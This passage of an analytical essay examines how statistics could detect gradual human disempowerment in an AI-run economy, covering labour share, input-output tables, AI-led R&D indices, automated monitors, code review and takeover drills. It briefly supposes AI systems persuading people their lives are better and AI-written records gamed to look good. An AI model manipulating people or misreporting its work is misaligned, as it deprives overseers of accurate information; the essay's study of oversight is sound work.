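People could also still respond in 2008. Governments rescued or nationalised banks, central banks lent enormous sums, and regulators later rewrote the rules. The evaluators who criticised the IMF could question its staff and read its documents. All of this depended on institutions that still controlled the banks or could take control of them. In Critch's story, people have lost that ability by the time they agree there is a problem. The warning therefore matters more for drift than it did for the banks, where a late response was very costly but still possible.

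In one respect, drift should be easier to measure than bank risk was before 2008. Analysts then had to estimate the chance of a future slump using data from years without one, but drift is a change in how the economy already works. Statisticians could find out now how much of a firm's output goes to households, who pays for the rest, and whether its staff have recently managed to run it without AI.

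## Measuring who receives the output and whose spending directs it

Statistical offices already publish many figures on who receives an economy's output and who pays for it. The offices designed most of these figures for other purposes, so anyone using them to look for drift has to work out how they would change in an AI-run economy and which harmless developments could change them in the same way.

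### The labour share

The labour share counts benefits such as health insurance as well as wages, but analysts differ over which other income and output to include. Published figures for the United States in 2026 therefore range from about 50% to 68%.

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of GDP as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. Their figure comes from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts that covers whole economies. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the series from 1950 in its FRED data service as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026). The share was 62.8% in 1950, 64.9% in 1970 and 56.8% in 2023, the lowest value so far. "Around 60%" is a fair average, but the share has fallen eight points since its peak.

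The record low of 53.8% for workers' share, reported in the news in February 2026, comes from a different series. McGeever, in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, called it a share of national income, but it covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. Both series were at about 64% in 2000, and the business share has fallen further since. Comparing the 60% with the 53.8% sets a long-run average for the whole economy against a recent quarter for part of it.

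In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported the latest official value, 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Two months earlier, the Bureau had published 52.8% for the second quarter, but it then revised its data, and the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that the second-quarter share is now about 53.4%. The first-quarter share was first 54.1% in Hiring Lab (2026), then 53.7% in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and is now about 54.0%. Journalists could thus correctly report a record low four times in 2026 while revisions moved the figures by up to about 0.6 percentage points. A change in one quarter means little, but the fall from 63.9% in early 2000 is far larger than any of these revisions.

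The labour share can fall while pay rises. An equation from econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, helps to explain why:

change in labour share = pay growth − inflation − productivity growth

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5% and productivity by 2.1%, while the labour share fell by 1.6%, or about 0.9 percentage points. For these figures to be consistent, the prices businesses received must have risen by about 4.0%. Consumer prices rose more slowly, so an hour's pay bought about 1.0% more than a year before, even though workers received a smaller share of what they produced.

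Some economists think the record lows give the wrong impression. DiSalvo and York (2026), in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, point out that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income covers depreciation and almost 10 cents goes in taxes on production and company profits. Neither reaches an owner. Without them, employees receive 68.3% of income, about the same as in the late 1940s. The choice of measure affects the level much more than the direction:

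| Earnings from work as a share of | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, including the self-employed | 64.9% (1970) | 56.8% (2023) |
| Nonfarm business output, including the self-employed | 63.9% (early 2000) | 53.0% (Q3 2026) |
| Gross domestic income, employees only | about 58% (1970) | 49.6% (Q3 2026) |
| Income after depreciation and taxes, employees only | about 75% (1970s) | 68.3% (Q2 2026) |

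Gross domestic income is the total everyone earns from production, and in theory it should equal GDP. The figures come from *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times.

A change as large as the one in the ten-year illustration would show up in both the gross and net labour share. If wages stayed at 60 while GDP grew from 100 to 250, the labour share would fall from 60% to 24% of GDP, and from 71% to 40% of net domestic product. The gross measure exaggerates the change when machines wear out quickly, so both are worth calculating.

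The cause of the fall in workers' share of income is harder to establish. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. Daco attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, hiring restraint and capital spending. DiSalvo and York's data fit this timing, since the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021. Daco does not expect the fall to stop by itself, and told Roytburg that workers' share could fall below 50%.

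Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI could already be helping to reduce the labour share, because it can do some of the tasks of highly paid staff. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but at a lower salary. The boom in AI equipment could also reduce the labour share, even if AI replaced no workers. Technology companies employ few people for their size, and over the past year they earned about 30% of the profits of S&P 500 companies, compared with less than 20% before the pandemic.

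The labour share also moves for reasons unrelated to automation or AI. The Commerce Department doesn't count profits that a law firm pays its partners as labour income, and tariff revenue adds to the part of income that doesn't go to workers. People could therefore watch the labour share fall for years and assume that an old trend was continuing.

The share could also stay high even as fewer people work. A billion dollars paid to a few hundred AI engineers counts as much as a billion paid to cleaners. Severance pay generally counts as earnings too, so the generous packages in Critch's story might keep the share up while people were leaving work.

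### Why rising pay is not an all-clear

The chart in which Kulveit and colleagues show wages growing and then collapsing was inspired by simulations that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. A much simpler invented economy can produce the same pattern. Each worker in it has ten machines, and a machine does any automated task as well as a person does. Buyers spend the same amount on every task, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people still do. If *a* is the automated fraction of tasks, then:

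wage = (10 × (1 − *a*) / *a*)^*a*

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 70% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 70% | 9.2 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.1 | 10% |

Early on, machines do some tasks cheaply and people concentrate on the rest, where their work becomes more valuable and their pay triples. Once machines do somewhat more than half the tasks, the same number of workers compete for fewer remaining tasks, and pay falls nearly to its starting level. More machines per worker would raise the peak and delay the fall. But once machines could do every task, a worker would earn only what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

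Output rises in every row, and everyone has a job throughout. The labour share falls from the start, long before wages do. Quickly rising pay should therefore not reassure an analyst if the labour share is falling.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 for Anthropic. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and the economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026).

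| Scenario | Tasks done by AI | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Annual GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% | nearly 12% |

Four years of growth at 15.4% would raise GDP by 77%, so the extreme scenario presumably reaches that rate only near the end. The boom would be hard to mistake for general prosperity, because unemployment reaches 18% among people who do cognitive work and overall unemployment exceeds the 10% peak that followed the 2008 crisis. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that in the modest scenario the effect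 of AI is hard to see in macroeconomic data, so there is no boom to reassure people.

Average wages rise even in the extreme scenario, but that seems to depend heavily on one assumption. The website The State of AI reports that when the economists halved it, GDP in that scenario was still 21.3% higher than without AI, but the average wage was 9.2% lower. The site attributes the difference to whether companies keep building data centres. This fits the invented economy above, where more machines per worker delay the fall in pay.

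### People who stop looking for work

The unemployment rate would reveal much less in Critch's story, because most of the displaced workers retire with a generous package, and statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one and have recently looked for one.

Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 60 work and 3 are looking for work. The unemployment rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%. Machines then take over half of the 60 jobs. Thirty-two workers accept retirement packages, and two jobseekers fill the two remaining vacancies. Now 30 people work and one is looking, so unemployment has fallen to 3.2%. The participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, has dropped from 63% to 31%.

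Participation would therefore be a much better guide in this case, although it also falls when a population ages or more young people study. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 removes most of that effect. Even then, it cannot distinguish people who were pushed out from people who were glad to leave, both of whom have lost the ability to strike.

American figures for November 2026 are a small example of how the measures can disagree. Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs while unemployment fell to 4%. The article attributes this to people leaving the labour force, but the statistic it quotes, a fall in the number of people outside the labour force who want a job, does not establish that. The job count and the unemployment rate also come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, which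 often disagree for a month or two.

### What reaches households

Household consumption is the simplest measure of whether output reaches people, and a rough measure of whose spending directs production. Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026) puts American consumer spending at 67.6% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to normal and far above the 32% at the end of the ten-year illustration.

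A low consumption share does not by itself indicate drift. In 1944 consumption was less than half of American GDP because the government rationed goods and encouraged people to save. In the late nineteenth century, businesses invested heavily in railways while most workers earned little. In both periods, people could easily see what the rest of the output was for, such as the war or the railways. A check on an AI-run economy would have to identify the purpose of the output that people don't consume just as specifically.

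A high consumption share can mislead too. People can keep spending for a while after their incomes weaken, and McGeever noted that American households were saving only 3.5% of their income, the least in more than three years. A few rich households can also do much of the spending. The accounts also don't show who chooses what to buy. If families let AI shopping agents pick their food, clothes and holidays, consumption would stay at 67% of GDP while people's preferences had less and less influence on what firms made.

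Median disposable income does not rise when only the richest households gain. Statisticians find it by ranking households by income after taxes and benefits and taking the middle household's income. Suppose five households have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so the average and the median are both 40. If the richest household's income rises to 360, the average jumps to 100 and the median stays at 40. Under drift in benefit, GDP per person would likewise rise faster than the median. However, the median is usually published only once a year, and many months late. It also would not fall if the government replaced everyone's wages with an equally large basic income, even though people would then depend on whoever paid for it.

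A median adjusted for average prices could still miss absolute disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think might begin with rising costs for goods that require a lot of land, energy or materials. For example, a family might spend 40% of its budget on food, housing and energy. If the price of these rises by 50% over ten years, the price of everything else falls by 60%, and hourly pay rises by 10%, then average prices weighted by those budget shares fall by 16% and real pay rises by 31%. Yet the family has to work 36% more hours to pay for the same food, housing and energy.

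Measuring prices in hours of work avoids this problem. Economists have long used this method to describe progress. Coyle cites William Nordhaus's finding that paying for an hour of good reading light took three hours of work in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. A statistical office could publish the hours of work needed to pay for a month's food, rent and electricity. For people without wages, it could give the cost as a share of their pension or benefit.

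Even the direction of ordinary real pay is currently in dispute. The bureau's measure of hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 1.0% more than consumer prices over the year to the third quarter. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, said in December that real wages had been lower than a year earlier for at least seven months. Anyone watching for a turning point in wages should choose a measure beforehand, because some measure will usually still be rising.

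If wages disappeared, people would depend more on what they owned. Federal Reserve data show that the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-owned company shares, so most people could not live on their dividends if profits replaced wages, however well the stock market did. Under drift, the share of company stock that people held directly might also shrink as AI-run firms bought stakes in one another. If five firms each owned 15% of each of the others, the other four would together hold 60% of the votes in each firm. On paper, the human shareholders would still be entitled to all the profits.

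### What surveys recorded in Egypt and Tunisia

Asking people how their lives are going can reveal things that income and price data don't show. The polling company Gallup asks people in more than 100 countries to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. They say which step they are on now and which they expect to be on in five years. Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they answer at least 7 for the present and at least 8 for the future.

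In Egypt, the share of people thriving in Gallup's surveys fell from 29% in 2005 to 11% in 2010, while the economy grew by about 5% to 7% a year in the second half of the 2000s. In Tunisia, where the economy grew more slowly, the share fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010. Gallup surveys about a thousand people in a typical country, so chance would rarely produce changes this large. Mass protests forced out the presidents of both countries in early 2011.

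An official who relied on GDP would have thought both countries were doing well, though the surveys gave reason to doubt it. But Gallup drew attention to the contrast only in February 2011, when Tunisia's president had already fled and crowds filled the centre of Cairo. Both cases were also chosen because revolutions happened. Judging how good a warning the surveys gave would require counting the countries where life evaluations fell just as far and no revolution followed.

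In an AI-run economy, the surveys would be most useful if growth continued while ordinary life got worse. They might detect the decline earlier than an annual income survey, especially if no price index included its cause, such as humiliating treatment by officials. They would give no warning in the good years of the production web, or if AI systems people talked to every day persuaded them that life was better than it was.

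### How much an AI-run sector sells to itself

None of these household measures isolates the AI-run firms. To find out whether such firms were forming a production web, an analyst could measure how much of their output they sold to one another and how much eventually helped to supply a household. Input-output tables, in which statistical offices record what each industry buys from every other, could provide these figures.

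The calculation uses a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The analyst first works out how much of each industry's product every industry needs to make one unit of its own. Call this table *A*. Then:

total output = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ × purchases by final buyers

*I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. It adds up all the output needed to supply a purchase. For a loaf of bread, that includes the loaf itself, the flour in it, the electricity that milled the flour, and so on.

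Imagine an economy with two sectors. For every 100 of sales, AI-run firms buy inputs worth 50 from one another and 20 from human-run firms. Human-run firms buy 25 from AI-run firms and 50 from one another. The inverse then gives the total output that each sector needs to produce:

| To supply a final buyer with 1 unit from | AI-run output needed | Human-run output needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run firms | 2.50 | 1.00 |
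| Human-run firms | 1.25 | 2.50 |

Households buy 40 from AI-run firms and 80 from human-run firms. These purchases require 2.5 × 40 + 1.25 × 80 = 200 of AI-run output. AI-run firms also buy new machines worth 60 from one another, which count as investment and require another 150 of AI-run output. In a later year, households buy the same amounts but the AI-run firms buy ten times as many machines.

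| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 180 | 720 |
| Output of AI-run firms | 350 | 1,700 |
| Bought by AI-run firms, as inputs or machines | 67% | 85% |
| Sold directly to households | 11% | 2% |
| Needed for household purchases, directly or indirectly | 57% | 12% |

The low direct sales to households would be alarming in either year, but they are misleading in the early year. Households then buy only 11% of the AI-run firms' output directly, but 57% of it goes into things they buy, much of it through human-run firms. Low direct sales can be normal, since a steelworks sells nothing directly to households either. The real sign of drift is the fall from 57% to 12%, which happens while GDP quadruples.

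The calculation treats all machines as serving only the firms that buy them, which understates the household share. A machine built this year may make bread for the next five years. If 30 of the machines each year replace ones that wore out while making things for households, the analyst should count those too. Producing them takes 75 of AI-run output, so the household share becomes 79% in the early year and 16% in the later one. The correction raises the share substantially in the early year but barely changes it in the later one. However, the analyst must know what the worn-out machines were making, and a web of AI-run firms could exaggerate its usefulness to households by labeling most of its machines as equipment for making household goods.

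Changes in company structure can also distort the result. If an AI-run firm splits into a mine and a steelworks, ore that used to move inside the firm is now sold between the two, so purchases between AI-run firms rise even though production hasn't changed. The share of output that households ultimately need is less sensitive to such changes, which is another reason to prefer it.

Imports are a problem too, because a national table covers only the domestic part of a supply chain. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with roughly $50 billion a year until 2023. If AI-run firms abroad supplied one another to make those computers, an American table would show only the final delivery.

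The largest obstacle is that no statistical office can currently fill in the row for AI-run firms, because industry codes group workplaces by what they produce. An AI-run copper mine and a human-run one have the same code, so their sales appear together. The code for computing services includes firms that only sell AI as well as any that AI runs. Changing the codes takes years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics moved its payroll survey to the 2022 codes in early 2023, but in November 2026 it was still publishing its productivity figures under the 2017 codes.

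A statistical office could avoid relying on the codes by asking firms in an existing business survey who makes their purchasing, pricing and hiring decisions, and then matching the answers to tax records. Belgium, for example, requires firms to report how much they sell each year to each Belgian business customer, and researchers already use those records to map supply chains. The office would have to trust the firms' answers, and because "AI-run" is a matter of degree, it would have to publish results for several definitions.

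Coyle offers a reason to think that a self-contained AI sector will never grow very large. She argues that output has economic value because it meets human needs, and that technologies take up less of the economy as they become cheap. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, though both are as essential as ever. If AI follows the same pattern, its share of spending should eventually shrink while growth moves to things people still find scarce, such as trust and personal relationships.

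Coyle's argument describes technologies that people buy for their own purposes well. But nothing in the national accounts ensures that it holds, because they record a machine at its price whether or not it ever serves a person. The argument is therefore more useful as a prediction to check. If AI services kept getting cheaper while AI-run firms made a growing share of all purchases, mostly from one another, the economy would no longer be behaving as it did after printing and electricity.

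### When every measure looks good

Suppose AI-run farms, mills and delivery firms supply all of a country's food. People eat everything these firms grow, so the firms score close to the maximum on the input-output calculation. Food takes fewer hours of work to buy, median income goes further and people report that their lives are improving. The firms keep their former managers on full pay to approve decisions the software has already made, which supports the labour share and the participation rate.

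These would also be the firms that the country would find hardest to do without. If the managers had forgotten how to plan a harvest, and no other supplier was left, the government could not refuse the firms' terms without risking hunger. Households would still be paying for all the bread, so spending data would not reveal the problem. To discover it, someone would have to order a change that the software had not recommended, or try to run a region's food supply without the software.

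## Measuring who decides and whether people could take over again

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of how much influence people still have, some for the economy and some for the state. They give no formulas, so a statistical office would first have to define each one.

| Proposed measure | Can anyone compute it today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP, apart from labour and capital | No | The accounts have no category for income earned by AI |
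| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Only inside firms that keep suitable records | Nobody has agreed what counts as "major" or "mainly" |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Only inside such firms | Payment records rarely show whether a person approved |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Roughly | Someone has to decide which industries are AI-heavy |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes | Complexity is a weak guide to who is in control |

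The AI share of GDP is hard to define. Suppose an AI-run firm adds 100 to GDP and pays 40 in wages. (These numbers, and those in the illustrations below, are invented.) The law does not let an AI system own anything, so in the accounts the other 60 belongs to the shareholders and AI earns nothing. An analyst might instead credit AI with the profit left after a normal return on the firm's buildings and machines, say 20, or with the full 100, because AI decides how the firm produces all of it. Only the last figure has much to do with control, and it depends on someone having labelled the firm as AI-run.

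Legislation is easier to measure, because a program can count the words, sentence lengths and cross-references in a legal code. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using complexity as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. But tax codes confused most taxpayers long before AI, and an AI system could draft a short, clear law that no legislator had thought about.

Software companies have better data on control because programmers record nearly every change and who approved it. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from software companies, and other industries may differ.

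### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, "collaborates", it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At AL5, it finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August,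 more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models assigned the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Written records could also bias the result. If an engineer explains an idea to a colleague over lunch and then asks Claude to carry it out, the records may contain only Claude's part. Outsiders can check little of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

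Even when measured accurately, the share of tasks led by AI can rise without people giving any up. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks, of which AI leads one. It then adds 34 tasks that nobody previously had time for, all led by AI. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, and people still lead the same 99. The share also doesn't reflect which tasks matter. A company where AI led 26% of the work, including the choice of what to build, would have handed over more control than a company where AI led 80% but people made that choice.

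In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out another gap in the definition of "leads". The definition requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand it.

Anthropic's oversight figures give some idea of how little human supervision AI agents can end up with. In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reached a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, so people saw about one in every one to two million this way. Engineers also look at the work of agents they direct, so people reviewed more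 than that in total. But AI had selected nearly everything the human monitors read.

### How users delegate

Anthropic's Economic Index covers a much wider group of people. It sorts conversations with Claude by how the user shares the work. In "augmentation", the user and Claude work on a task together, for example by revising a draft in turns. In "automation", the user hands over the task and has little further involvement.

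In the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic classed just over half of the conversations in its chat service as augmentation, but automation dominated where businesses had connected their own software to Claude. A few months earlier, Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) had reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". Because the index classifies conversations, that figure is better read as a share of business use than as a share of companies. Automation had been slightly ahead in the chat service in the edition before January's, and Anthropic published another edition in June 2026, so a trend is better judged from several editions.

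Counting conversations is a poor way to measure how much control people have handed over. A shopkeeper might write one program that asks Claude to price 10,000 items every night. That could count as 10,000 delegated tasks, although the shopkeeper made one decision and can reverse it tomorrow. A company's directors might discuss with Claude whether to close a factory, then do whatever it recommends. That would count as one conversation, probably classified as augmentation.

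The index also depends on having a user whose behaviour can be classified. Another Anthropic study, of how people direct the programming tool Claude Code, covers about 400,000 sessions, all interactive. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created the tool, describing a stage of adoption in which Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was pushing towards that stage. At a company that reached it, most delegation would be from one AI system to another, and data on users would cover less and less of the company's activity.

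### Whether human review keeps up

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

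| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were not simply doing less, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

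The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, called the revert rate, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is. But a steady revert rate is compatible with very different kinds of review, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. Three imaginary firms show how:

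| | Careful review | Shallow review | Good code, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Stopped by reviewers | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Noticed later and reversed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faults nobody has noticed | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Merge rate** | **96%** | **99%** | **100%** |
| **Revert rate** | **1%** | **1%** | **1%** |

A manager could tell the firms apart by planting 20 harmless mistakes and counting how many the reviewers caught. If reviewers caught planted mistakes as often as real ones, they would find about 16 in the first firm, four in the second and none in the third. The third firm's good record depends entirely on the AI continuing to write good code. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal to have a company direct an AI system to sabotage its research and check whether its safeguards notice. They object that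 this mainly tests automated safeguards, not what the staff understand.

Other studies of code review disagree about the direction of change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. The projects skipped review far more often for tests than for bug fixes, which suggests that they were judging where mistakes would matter. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review, and Bodkin and colleagues find fewer human comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. The studies use different samples and definitions, and a single careless click can be enough for a change to count as reviewed.

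Counting approvals alone would not reveal a loss of human control. At a hypothetical AI-run firm, ten employees each spend five hours a day approving the firm's decisions, and checking one properly takes ten minutes.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved by a person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minutes available per decision | 30 | 3 | 0.6 |
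| Share that staff could check properly | 100% | 30% | 6% |

By year 4 the employees have 36 seconds for each decision, yet the firm can truthfully report that a person approved every one. They would have more control if they picked 100 of the 5,000 decisions at random and spent 30 minutes on each. The share approved by a person would fall to 2%, but if one decision in 20 were harmful, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that day. If only one of the 5,000 were harmful, they would miss it 98% of the time, so they would also have to check the largest decisions individually.

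Minutes per decision can also mislead. The figure may fall because the decisions have become smaller or the summaries clearer, or stay high because reviewers leave the page open during lunch. It is more convincing when combined with the number of decisions reviewers change and the number of planted mistakes they find.

Moving code review from people to AI might reduce faults. But programmers also learn how a system works by reviewing one another's code, and they would need that knowledge if they ever had to run the system themselves.

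### Whether people could resume the work

A takeover drill would directly test whether people could take over again. People would run a process without the AI for a set time, while observers record how long they take to get it going, how much they produce and what serious mistakes they make.

People would not have to match the AI's output to pass the drill. Suppose a region stores enough food for ten days, and people need 25 days to restart its mills and deliveries, after which they can produce 70% of the usual amount. That might be enough to live on, but the region would first go 15 days without food. The drill would show that the region needed larger stocks or faster training.

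Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying on airliners. In 2014, NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to computers, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

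If the same holds for AI-run firms, former managers of a mill might remember how to operate the machines but not how to decide how much grain to buy. A drill would give a false sense of security if it tested only whether they could operate the machines, or if everybody expected it. In an earlier experiment, Casner and two colleagues found that airline pilots responded well when emergencies were presented as in training, but much less well when similar ones surprised them.

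In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff took over by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand, and they restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and they knew how to use them. A company that had removed the switches to save money would have looked more efficient before the attack, but its staff could not have restored power this way.

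Grid operators also prepare for a complete blackout. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so operators keep some that can start without it, and North American rules require a test of each of these at least every three years. But operators don't black out a whole country to practise restarting it, and drills at AI-run firms would have the same limitation. A steelworks might pass because its AI-run supplier kept delivering ore and its AI-run power company kept supplying electricity. Even if every firm in a production web passed separately, people might still be unable to restart them together.

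Drills reduce output, and firms would be tempted to hold them in their simplest departments. For companies that develop AI, Bodkin and colleagues propose a test that reduces output less, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must know the design and the process thoroughly, but need not explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the industry understands. If they fail, development stops until they can show they understand the work. A unit that fails repeatedly is barred from making releases.

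The proposal addresses a real worry that people will stop understanding work they hand to AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at finding faults than those who learned it without AI. Because those developers were learning something new, the experiments provide little evidence about how fast experienced staff lose skills. An audit also tests only whether people can explain the work, and someone who can describe a harvest plan perfectly might still be unable to draw up the next one.

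### Pilots and fund managers

People often hand over important decisions without losing control. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane, and most savers could not explain their fund manager's trades. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) says he does not know how an Amazon warehouse works but trusts that there are reasons for what happens in it. He also does not think it is inherently bad for AI systems to understand things that no human does.

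*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* agrees that delegation does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace whoever acts for them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A saver who distrusts a fund manager can move the money. An airline can dismiss a pilot, and after a crash investigators can find the cause and regulators can change the rules. Christiano worries about a world where hardly any human knows what is going on and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A dissatisfied customer could then switch only to another firm run the same way, and would rely on AI for advice about which was better.

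Air travel would look alarming by the first two measures, because passengers lead none of the flying and delegate all of it. The objection is therefore right about anyone who treats the R&D Automation Index or the Economic Index as a measure of lost control. Claude's rise to 26% means more would go wrong if human oversight failed, but it is not evidence that oversight has failed.

The objection is weaker for review. A second pilot and licensed examiners, not the passengers, check a pilot's work, and they know how to fly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers might make up for the drop, unless they tend to miss the same mistakes that AI authors make. He and colleagues did not plant mistakes to test whether reviewers would catch them, so their data do not show whether the company's staff could still challenge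 its software effectively.

The reply to the objection depends most on takeover drills. An airline can dismiss a pilot because many others have passed regular simulator checks. If nobody else could do an AI system's work, the legal right to dismiss it would be of little use.

It may also be impossible for everyone to take back control from AI at once, even if each person could do so alone. In September 2008, so many savers tried to withdraw from the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money market fund, that it stopped paying withdrawals. Trained people can run short in the same way. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI-run bakeries, each needing two human planners to run without AI, and 300 people still know the job. Any one bakery could pass a drill in running without AI, but only 150 could switch back in the same week.

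## Checking figures that AI-run firms help to produce

Most of the measures described so far rely on records that firms supply. At an AI-run firm, software would write those records, and its training might have rewarded it for records that look good. Before trusting a figure, an analyst therefore needs to know where it comes from and whether anyone outside the firm could contradict it.

### From a payroll to a published figure

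The American jobs report combines the three main sources of official statistics: company returns, tax records and surveys of the public. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, explains how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the report. Each month BLS asks a sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls. It soon publishes a first estimate, then revises it as late answers arrive. Once a year it corrects the estimates with unemployment insurance records, which come from employers and cover about 97% of jobs. In a separate survey, government interviewers visit or phone about 60,000 households each month to ask who is working or looking for work, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*.

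The revisions can be large. BLS first estimated that employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then changed the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000.

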